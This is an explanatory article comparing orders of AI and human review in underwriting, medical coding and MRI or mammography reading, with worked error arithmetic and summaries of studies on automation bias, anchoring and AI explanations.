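# AI-first review with human verification in insurance underwriting, medical coding and MRI reading

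## Three kinds of review and the possible orders of machine and human

In AI-first review with human verification, software produces an answer to a case and a qualified person checks it before it takes effect. Life insurers use this approach to sort applicants by risk, hospitals use it to turn medical records into billing codes, and radiology departments use it to read scans. The person can also answer first, with the software brought in afterwards, and there are several other arrangements. The choice determines what the person already knows when judging the case, and that may affect which mistakes get through.

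### An application, a discharge summary and a scan

A life insurance underwriter decides whether an insurer should cover someone's life and on what terms. For example, a 46-year-old man might apply for twenty years of cover and disclose that he takes tablets for high blood pressure. The underwriter reads his application form and whatever else the insurer has obtained, perhaps a prescription history, a blood test or a letter from his doctor, and estimates how his chance of dying during the term compares with that of other men his age. The underwriter then assigns him a risk class, which fixes the premium, or refuses cover, postpones the decision or asks for more evidence. If the class is too favourable, the insurer collects too little for twenty years, because it usually cannot reprice the policy. If it is too harsh, the man overpays, buys elsewhere or goes without cover. Hardly anyone finds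 out whether the class was right, because most policyholders outlive the term whatever their class, and a single early death does not prove that the class was wrong.

A clinical coder works on a hospital stay after it has ended. The coder reads the discharge summary, a doctor's account of why the patient came in and what the staff found and did, and translates it into codes from a standard list such as the International Classification of Diseases. For example, if a 78-year-old woman came in with pneumonia, also has chronic heart failure, and has a summary containing the words "sepsis ruled out", the coder should enter pneumonia as the main diagnosis, add heart failure as a secondary one and leave sepsis out. In the United States and many other countries, these codes determine how much the hospital is paid for the stay. Wrongly adding sepsis could move the stay into a higher-paying group and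 expose the hospital to a demand for repayment or an accusation of fraud. Omitting heart failure could cost the hospital money it had earned. Either error also enters the statistics that health authorities compile from the codes. A second coder can check the codes against the same documents the next day, which is not possible with an underwriter's decision.

The radiologist's patient is a 64-year-old man with a raised blood level of PSA, a protein that both prostate cancer and harmless enlargement of the prostate can increase. The radiologist examines several series of MRI images, each showing a different property of the tissue, and scores any suspicious area from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale (Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System), where 5 means that significant cancer is very likely. A urologist uses the report to recommend for or against a biopsy, often using a score of 3 as the threshold.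 If the radiologist misses a tumour, it keeps growing. A false alarm puts a healthy man through a biopsy, which carries some risk of bleeding and infection. The biopsy result provides a check on the radiologist's reading, but only for men who have a biopsy.

Radiologists measure these two errors with sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test picks out, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Neither means much alone, because a reader who called every scan suspicious would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. In its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of detection software take both figures from readers' explicit decisions, such as whether to recall a patient, and not infer them from a rating scale. For prostate MRI, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration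 in radiology* (Kocak and Cuocolo, 2026) cites a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 examinations. Without AI, and counting a score of 3 or more as positive, the readers reached a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 46.7%. At that threshold, they would flag about 94 of every 100 men with significant cancer and about 53 of every 100 men without it.

Sensitivity and specificity are less well suited to medical coding and underwriting. A coder chooses from tens of thousands of codes, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one stay. Someone who entered eight right codes and eight wrong ones would still have a specificity above 99.9%, although half of the entered codes would be wrong. The share of entered codes that are correct is a more useful measure for coding. An underwriter sorts people into several ordered classes, so sensitivity makes sense only once someone has framed a yes-or-no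 question, such as whether the file contained a condition that rules out the standard rate, and supplied the right answer.

### Five arrangements

A preliminary decision is an answer, such as a code, a finding or a risk class, that is recorded or displayed before the person responsible has decided. It can come from a person or a machine. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes a British lung cancer screening trial in which a radiographer read each CT scan first and recorded the nodules. The radiologist then received those recordings and could accept, reject or amend each one. The radiologist would be in much the same position if software had recorded the nodules.

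In a *machine-first* arrangement, the reviewer sees the machine's answer before forming their own. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a study of AI-assisted decisions, describes an "AI-first" workflow in which the AI makes a recommendation and the person then decides whether to accept it. Radiologists call AI used this way the "first reader". *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (2024) describes a version in which the software analyses the images and the radiologist makes a diagnosis from the candidates it finds. If the radiologist looks only at those candidates, no human examines a tumour that the software missed. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reported that no system in which the radiologist only checks the AI's results was yet licensed for clinical work.

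In *human-first* review, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the machine's, and may then revise it. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the reviewer had formed a view before the machine's appeared. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested a two-step workflow of this kind in *Who Goes First?*, in which veterinary radiologists had to enter provisional diagnoses for a dog's X-ray before clicking a button to see the software's output. Radiologists call this use of AI a "second reader". In 2017 the FDA authorised a program called QuantX as a second reader for breast MRI scans, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*.

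With *both at once*, the software's output is on screen throughout. The FDA calls this concurrent reading, meaning that the clinician can consult the software's marks at any time during the interpretation. One radiologist may study the images before looking at the marks, while another starts with the marks. Writers often count this as AI-first. The one-step workflow of Fogliato and colleagues, for instance, showed the X-ray and the software's findings together, so strictly speaking their experiment compares both at once with human-first. This comparison addresses a slightly different question from what happens when a person starts from a finished answer.

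Machine and person can also give *independent answers*, neither seeing the other's, with a third party to settle any differences. Kocak and Cuocolo describe a breast screening programme that came close to this. Two radiologists completed their readings as usual, and if neither saw a reason to recall the woman but the software flagged her images, the case went to an arbitrator. The programme found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened, with few extra recalls. Unlike the first readers, the arbitrator sees only cases that have already produced a disagreement.

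The last arrangement is *routing*, in which the machine determines which cases a person sees, or how many people see them. In a companion guidance, the FDA gives the example of a program that identifies patients with normal MRI scans, so that no clinician reads those scans. A milder version changes only the number of readers. Kocak and Cuocolo report a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations in which the software replaced the second radiologist whenever its reading matched the first radiologist's, and a second radiologist read the rest. This cut second human readings by up to 87%. The design combines routing with independent answers, and many real systems are similar mixtures.

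Only radiology has anything like settled names for these arrangements. The table applies them to the other two jobs by analogy.

| Arrangement | Life insurance application | Discharge summary | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-first | The file opens on a proposed risk class, which the underwriter confirms or changes | The coder starts from a list of suggested codes | The radiologist starts from areas that the software has marked and scored |
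| Human-first | The underwriter enters a class, then sees the model's | The coder enters codes, then sees the software's | The radiologist scores the scan, then the marks appear |
| Both at once | The proposed class stays beside the evidence | Suggestions stay beside the text as the coder reads | Marks stay available over the images |
| Independent answers | A senior underwriter settles differences between underwriter and model | A senior coder settles differences between coder and software | Another radiologist settles differences between radiologist and software |
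| Routing | Simple applications go through without an underwriter | Simple stays receive codes without a coder | Scans that the software classes as normal skip the radiologist |

### Borderline cases

These arrangements differ in whether the reviewer already has an answer to the question when judging it. This matters because a first answer can pull a later judgement towards it (anchoring), and because people sometimes defer to a machine, following its wrong advice or missing what it failed to flag (automation bias). In some common designs, it is hard to say whether the reviewer already has an answer.

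Hospitals run triage software that looks for urgent findings, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves those scans to the top of the reading list. Under the US regulation on such software, as reproduced by FindLaw, the device does not mark a location in the image or remove cases from the queue. According to the entry in the FDA's *Product Classification* database, its image analysis provides only triage and notification. But a radiologist who gets a notification from a program that looks only for bleeding knows that the program has detected possible bleeding, and Kocak and Cuocolo note that readers typically see triage output before they see the images. The risks they list include over-reliance on the flag and too little attention to the scans left at the bottom of the queue.

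So a visible flag is a prior answer, but only a yes or no on a single condition, without a location. If the software reorders the list silently, the radiologist has no answer, or at most a hint from the scan's position. Silent reordering is scheduling rather than routing, because every scan still reaches a radiologist, and it can be worth having for the scheduling alone. In one hospital deployment that Kocak and Cuocolo cite, the average time to a report on scans showing a clot in the lung fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.

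Kocak and Cuocolo class draft text as concurrent support, together with marks and scores. A pre-filled draft report goes further than a mark in one respect, because it sits where the radiologist's own words would go and leaving it unchanged amounts to agreeing with it. If the report on the 64-year-old already reads "no suspicious lesion" when the radiologist opens his scan, the arrangement is in practice machine-first. The same is true of a coding screen that already lists sepsis. The arrangement is not machine-first if the radiologist has dictated the findings and the software only writes them up, since the draft then contains the radiologist's own answer. A stock template that reads "normal" for every patient falls in between. It contains no information about this particular scan, but leaving it unchanged still records a finding.

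Suppose an insurer runs a model over applications that its underwriters have already decided, and uses a hidden score to pick files for audit. This arrangement is routing, because the score determines how many people see each file. The first underwriter decided without seeing an answer from the machine. The auditor does not see the score either, but if only the top-ranked files are audited, receiving a file hints that something is wrong with it. Mixing in randomly drawn files weakens the hint. If the file also shows the class that the underwriter chose, the auditor is checking a human answer while looking at it (dependent verification). An insurer that wants a fresh opinion has to hide both the machine's answer and the underwriter's.

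In a related radiology design, software compares the finished report with its own reading of the images and raises an alert only where they differ. This is human-first, since the radiologist finishes the report before any alert appears. But a radiologist who knows how the system works can take the absence of an alert as a sign that the software's reading matched the report.

### "AI-first" as a division of tasks

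The phrase "AI-first" has another meaning in radiology. Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, used it in *Beyond Assistance*, a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They argued that software and radiologists should take separate parts of the work. RSNA, the journal's publisher, describes their three models in a 2025 press release, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In the AI-first sequential model, the software does an early part of the job, such as gathering clinical context from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the doctor-first sequential model, the radiologist begins and the software takes on complementary tasks such as generating the report and recommending follow-up. The case allocation model divides cases by complexity and clarity, so that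 software handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two handle the rest together.

For the man with the raised PSA, AI-first in this sense might mean that software summarizes his earlier blood tests and biopsies before the radiologist opens the scan. A bad summary could mislead the radiologist, for example by leaving out a biopsy, but it would not propose a score, as machine-first review would. Doctor-first also differs from human-first, because the software in the doctor-first model may never give its own answer to the radiologist's question, so the radiologist may have nothing to compare with their own reading. Only case allocation closely matches one of the five arrangements, which is routing.

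Rajpurkar and Topol expect the boundaries between their categories to "often blur", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, and one of their own examples shows how. They suggest that a trauma centre might use the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight. If the software reviews the X-rays itself, rather than only collecting background for them, the radiologist who takes over receives an answer to the very question they are meant to answer, so this is machine-first review after all.

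The case for separation starts from how radiologists use software. Rajpurkar, a co-founder of a company that develops radiology software, told Orenstein (2025) in *Getting Along With AI* that radiologists sometimes defer too much to the software's suggestions and sometimes discount valid findings. He called case allocation the most promising remedy. If seeing the software's answer causes these problems, withholding it should help. But when software handles a case alone, there is no radiologist who might catch its mistake, so the proposal depends on how accurate the software is on the cases it receives. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in real clinics to measure this.

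## How many errors survive a human check: the arithmetic

A reviewer who checks a machine's answers removes some of its errors but also adds a few by changing right answers to wrong ones. The check improves accuracy only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. The numbers in this section are invented unless they come from a named study.

### Checking an answer the machine has already given

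Call the machine's error rate *e*. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the machine's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *o*, is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Two kinds of error remain after the check: those the reviewer failed to correct, *e*(1 − *c*), and those the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*o*. So:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

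Suppose software proposes the main diagnosis code for 1,000 hospital stays and gets 5% of them wrong. A coder with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2% corrects 20 of the 50 errors and leaves 30. The coder also changes 19 of the 950 correct codes to wrong ones. After 1,000 checks, the hospital has 49 wrong codes instead of 50.

If the supplier improves the software so that only 20 codes are wrong, the coder corrects 8 of these, leaves 12, and wrongly changes about 20 of the 980 correct ones. That makes about 32 errors, compared with 20 from the software alone. The final result is still better than with the old software, but the check now adds more errors than it removes, because the coder has fewer errors to catch and more correct codes to change by mistake.

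The check reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*o*, which rearranges to:

*c*/*o* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the machine gives for every wrong one, which is 19 at an error rate of 5% and 49 at 2%. The coder's ratio of catch rate to false override rate is 40 to 2, or 20, just above the 19 needed with the old software and well below the 49 needed with the new. To break even with the new software at the same catch rate, the coder would have to cut false overrides from 2% to about 0.8%.

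Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out the same formula for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They pointed out that even a perfect machine leaves a final error rate of *o*, so the coder above would still get 2% of codes wrong. They also showed that the benefit of improving the software depends on which errors the designers remove. In their invented example, 90% of women with cancer have easy-to-read mammograms and 10% have difficult ones, and readers using the software miss 189 of every 1,000 cancers. Cutting the software's failures on the easy mammograms by a factor of ten reduces this only to 187, because readers do almost as well on those when the software fails. The same improvement on the rarer difficult mammograms reduces it to 171.

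The coder's two rates may change when the software does. Better software probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining errors could be harder to catch. Strigini and colleagues also thought that readers might become less attentive if they noticed that the machine had improved. The rates also depend on what the machine displays. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time. Participants were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's if its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well. Such a signal can help a reviewer catch more errors without overriding more right answers.

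### When the reviewer has already answered

In human-first review, the human and the machine each give an initial answer, so each case falls into one of four groups: both are right, both are wrong, only the human is wrong, or only the machine is wrong. Suppose the human is wrong in 10% of cases and the machine in 5%, and that their errors are independent, meaning that the machine is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the human is. Out of 1,000 cases, both are then wrong in 5, only the machine is wrong in 45, only the human is wrong in 95, and both are right in 855.

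After seeing the machine's answer, the reviewer either keeps their own or switches. Let *p* be the share of cases with only the human wrong in which the reviewer switches to the machine's answer, and *q* the share of cases with only the machine wrong in which the reviewer does so. The first kind of switch removes an error and the second creates one. If *h* is the human's error rate:

final error rate = *he* + (1 − *p*)*h*(1 − *e*) + *q*(1 − *h*)*e*

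The table shows the calculation for two reviewers. Reviewer A switches in 70% of the cases where switching would help and 20% of those where it would hurt. Reviewer B is more cautious and switches in 50% and 10% of those cases, respectively.

| Before the reviewer sees the machine's answer | Cases | Errors left by A | Errors left by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the human wrong | 95 | 28.5 | 47.5 |
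| Only the machine wrong | 45 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 42.5 | 57 |

The human alone would make 100 errors and the machine alone 50. Reviewer A makes fewer errors than either. Reviewer B makes fewer than the human alone, but would make fewer still by accepting every answer from the machine. B follows bad advice half as often as A but also rejects more good advice, and in this example the machine gives good advice about twice as often as bad.

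Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a general version of this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the reviewer changes nothing when the two answers agree, the combination beats both human and machine if and only if the reviewer is right more often than not when they stick to their own answer against the machine's, and the machine is right more often than not when the reviewer switches to its answer. Reviewer B fails the first condition because they stuck to a wrong answer 47.5 times and a right one 40.5 times.

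The machine-first formula gives the same totals if *c* and *o* describe the final answers, so order affects accuracy only by changing *c* and *o*. Reviewer A ends up right on 72% of the machine's errors and wrong on 3% of its right answers, a ratio of 24, which is above the threshold of 19. Reviewer B's rates are 81% and 5%, a ratio of about 16, which is below it. The 49 errors in the coding example and the 42.5 here don't show which order is better, because both depend on invented rates.

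The four-cell calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers and that nobody corrects a case that both the human and the machine got wrong. With two answers, a human and a machine that are both wrong must agree, so nothing prompts a second look. A coder and a program choosing from thousands of codes can make different mistakes, and the disagreement may lead the coder to recheck the record and find the right code or pick another wrong one. Even with two answers, people sometimes change an answer that matches the machine's. Campagner and colleagues give counts from an experiment in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of abnormal growths in the bowel, before and after seeing the output of a real AI tool. The endoscopists ended up right in 245 of the 1,371 decisions where their first answer and the tool's were both wrong, and ended up wrong in 173 of the 6,637 where both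 were right.

The machine-first formula needs neither simplification, because it compares only the machine's answer with the final one. By those counts, the endoscopists caught 42% of the tool's errors and overrode 5.5% of its right answers. Their ratio of 7.6 was far above the 2.7 they needed, as the tool was wrong 27% of the time. Their final error rate was 20%, against 23% before they saw its output. In another of the experiments, 12 radiologists classified knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. They caught 66% of its errors, a much better catch rate, but overrode 20% of its right answers. Their ratio was 3.3 and they needed 4.1, so they finished with an error rate of 23% where the AI alone had 20%. (The published counts for the knee experiment add up to 1,548 decisions, although 12 radiologists and 120 scans should give 1,440, so these percentages are approximate.)

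The human-machine combination outperformed both the human and the machine alone in three of the seven experiments that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the unaided clinicians. They call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Their counts point more towards clinicians giving good advice too little weight (under-reliance). In each of those four experiments, clinicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice at least five times as often as they gave up a right answer for wrong advice.

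### Why order would not matter to a perfect reviewer

A reviewer who gave every piece of evidence its proper weight would reach the same conclusion whichever piece came first. Take the man with the raised PSA, and suppose that for every man like him with significant cancer there are three without, so the odds are 1 to 3. The radiologist sees a kind of dark area that is four times as common in men with cancer, which multiplies the odds by 4 and makes them 4 to 3. The software then flags the scan. If it flags men with cancer three times as often as men without, the odds become 12 to 3, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the flag had come first, it would have made the odds even, and the dark area would then have made them 4 to 1.

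If the software is reacting to the same dark area as the radiologist, its flag adds less than this calculation assumes. But a perfect reviewer would discount the flag accordingly, and by the same amount whether they saw it before or after reading the scan themselves.

Any difference between the orders must therefore come from the ways real reviewers fall short of this ideal. They may anchor on the first answer they see, whether it is the machine's or their own. They may also search the images less thoroughly after seeing the machine's marks, and so miss some of the evidence. Researchers can't work out by arithmetic how large these effects are or which order they harm more, so they run experiments that vary the order.

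### Errors that human and machine share

Assuming that software and human errors are independent is generous, because both can miss the same things. A faint tumour is hard for both software and radiologists to find. If a discharge summary leaves out the patient's heart failure, neither a coder nor a program reading only that summary can code it.

More errors can remain after review when human and machine errors overlap more, even if neither's accuracy changes. Suppose the human still makes 100 errors and the machine 50, but they coincide in 25 cases rather than 5. There are now 75 cases where only the human is wrong and 25 where only the machine is. If Reviewer A switches at the same rates as before, 22.5 errors remain in the first group and 5 in the second, along with all 25 shared errors, for a total of 52.5. That is slightly more than the machine would make alone, whereas Reviewer A made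 fewer than the machine when only 5 errors were shared.

In the endoscopy counts, the endoscopists were wrong in 23% of their first judgements and the tool in 27%. Both were wrong in 13% of decisions, about twice the 6% expected if their errors were independent. The endoscopists still did better than the tool, partly because they corrected some of the shared errors.

This is why Strigini and colleagues argued that a detection program could be very useful if it were especially good at finding the cancers that readers find hardest, even if it were much worse at finding most others. A buyer who compared programs by average accuracy would reject it. Image-classification tests in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) suggest that a person may complement a machine better than a second machine does. Pairs of one human and one machine would be more accurate than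 pairs of machines if a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever either member of a pair had given it.

Shared errors are also hard to notice, because people take agreement as confirmation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. People were more likely to follow the advice when shown that the two sources agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the sources agreed or not.

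### How an average can hide missed cases

So far, this section has counted a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. When a condition is rare, the resulting average depends almost entirely on how the reviewer handles healthy people. Strigini and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer, so a program that cleared everyone would be more than 99% accurate but find no cancers.

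A human check can lower the overall error rate and still miss more disease than the software alone. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a cancer. The software misses 2 of them and wrongly flags 48 healthy people, making 50 errors. The reviewer dismisses 20 of the false alarms but finds neither missed cancer, a catch rate of 40%. The reviewer also changes 19 of the 950 right answers to wrong ones, a false override rate of 2%, by flagging 18 more healthy people and dismissing 1 cancer that the software had found. These are the same rates as in the coding example, and the total again falls from 50 errors to 49. But missed cancers rise from 2 to 3, and sensitivity drops from 80% to 70%.

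The remedy is to apply the formula twice, once to people with the condition and once to people without it, and then decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Strigini and colleagues did the first of these calculations, modelling only women with cancer. Averaging over different kinds of case or reader can cause a similar problem. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, they warned that common assessment methods can miss cases in which a computer aid makes decisions worse.

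### Do human and machine together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, they did worse by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

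The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Assigning a risk class or a PI-RADS score is closer to these tasks than to open-ended ones such as writing. The combination beat both the human and the AI by 0.46 on average when the human was more accurate alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

One study in the meta-analysis gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks, with AI systems that were each right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the formula, skill would then raise the catch rate and lower the false override rate. This is a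 hypothesis that the meta-analysis did not test directly.

These averages are weak evidence about any particular workflow. Results varied widely between experiments, whose participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, but Vaccaro and colleagues' comparisons do not separate people who answered before seeing the AI's output from those who answered after. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task, as Rajpurkar and Topol propose for radiology. Those three showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the human or the AI alone, but with so few results this could easily be chance.

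The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the first analysis. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The automated method is also largely untested, because the researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in different generations of AI. A hospital or insurer that only compares its reviewers with and without the machine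 will probably see an improvement, but it won't learn whether the machine alone would have made fewer errors.

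## What the machine's answer does to the reviewer's judgement

A reviewer's catch rate and false override rate depend on whether the reviewer follows the machine's answer, resists it, or searches less carefully because of it. Most experiments on these responses come from radiology, especially mammography, so applying their results to coders or underwriters relies on analogy.

### Five effects and how to tell them apart

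Suppose that software marks a harmless patch in the prostate of the man with the raised PSA, and a radiologist who would have dismissed the patch when working alone gives it a score of 4. Following a wrong flag is called automation bias by commission. If the software instead leaves a tumour unmarked, and a radiologist who would have found it without the software reports a clear scan, that is automation bias by omission. A single case can't show either bias, because radiologists also make both mistakes without software. Researchers have to compare readings made with and without the machine's output, or with correct and incorrect output.

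Anchoring can lead to the same wrong answers as deferring to a machine, but it would do so even if the first answer had come from a colleague. Researchers can test for this by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label, and two studies that did so suggest that people don't simply defer to a machine because it is a machine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-ray advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, reports that the X-ray experts in that study rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label. The follow-up gave correct advice to physicians without that expertise. The label barely changed their ratings, but they diagnosed more accurately when they believed the advice came from an AI.

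When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's figure. An expert who first estimated 40%, saw the AI's figure of 60% and settled on 50% would have given the advice a weight of 0.5. The AI's figure influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own earlier ones. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but a perfect reviewer would also move towards good advice. They note that going halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, and that people on average go only about 30% of the way. Wrong advice overturned a correct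 first judgement about 7% of the time, which is a clearer sign of harm. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the estimates less accurate.

Reduced search is one possible cause of omission. The radiologist may never look at the unmarked tumour, or may look straight at it and dismiss it because the software did not mark it. The report is the same in both cases, so researchers tell the two apart with an eye tracker, a camera that records where people look and for how long.

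Under-reliance shows up when the machine is right and the reviewer's final answer is still wrong. A reviewer can give the machine too little weight on average and still accept some of its wrong answers, so evidence of under-reliance does not rule out automation bias.

### Cancers that the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured omission and search together. It is a conference abstract; the full paper appeared in *Radiology* on 14 July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial program from Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the program failed. It missed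 14 cancers and falsely marked 14 women who had none. It correctly marked 26 cancers and left 6 healthy women unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (about 10 cancers) and 39% with it (5 or 6). That is a fall of 32 percentage points, or 45%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes sensitivity as "32 percent higher" without AI, but in relative terms it was 82% higher.

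The readers' median specificity on the 14 mammograms with false marks rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. It should have fallen if they had been following the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case that may explain the rise. Six of the ten readers wrongly chose to recall a healthy woman without AI, but only two did with AI, even though the program had placed three marks on her images. Two of the marks scored 35 and the third scored 10. If the readers saw such low scores, they may have taken the marks as reassurance.

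Both changes mean that the readers recalled fewer women, and they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, whatever the program had marked. If so, their sensitivity should also have fallen on the 26 cancers that the program found. All the readers worked without AI first, so practice or a change of habit over the six weeks could also have contributed to the difference.

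The changes in gaze were much smaller. On the cancers the program missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. (A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot.) On the mammograms with false marks, fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie links the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the abstract and a passage Hall quotes from the paper both link them to the false marks. Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected lesions to reduced search. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems small beside the loss of nearly half the cancers these readers had found unaided. Some readers probably looked at a tumour and dismissed it. To check this, researchers would have to count how often each reader's gaze landed on the tumour.

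Searching less of the image helps when the AI's marks are in the right places. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. If the marks are in the wrong places, the reader may stop searching before reaching the tumour. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* describes earlier work in which relying on such marks was more harmful when they were on screen from the start.

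Marks also take time to check. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Lowering the program's threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but produce more marks to check.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

An earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the breast-imaging counterpart of PI-RADS. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

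*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks the results down by experience. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but it contained only five people.

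These gaps compare readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, so they combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The catch rate rose from 20% among the least experienced readers to 46% among the most experienced, while the false override rate hardly changed, at 20% and 18%. Experience helped these readers reject wrong suggestions without making them much more likely to accept right ones.

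### Whether explanations help

Reviewers might spot bad answers more easily if the software shows the basis for each answer. In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the image that supposedly informed the advice (a local explanation). Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison (a global explanation).

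When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw a typical example. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with an example, a difference that could be due to chance. The boxes therefore helped physicians accept good advice but showed no sign of helping them reject bad advice. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers worried that this could increase over-reliance, but their accuracy figures did not establish that it had.

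Two of the X-rays illustrate errors of commission and omission. The first was normal, and 92% of physicians given correct advice called it normal, but only 17 of the 56 whose advice was pneumonia did. The second showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. With correct advice, 88% of physicians diagnosed it, but only 10 of the 48 whose advice was "normal" did. Every physician had opened the X-ray before the advice appeared, although none had to record a diagnosis first.

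A 2026 study of breast imaging had a more encouraging result for heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the software. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI recommendations, and then with both recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the advice appeared before the readers made their own decision, they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When it appeared afterwards, they abandoned a correct first answer in 33.9% and 17.2% of cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* says that AI can "make the error more persuasive". Filippo Pesapane, who led the study at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, used similar words about a confident algorithm, not about explanations. The article also calls the second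 error anchoring, although readers who anchored on their own answer would have kept it.

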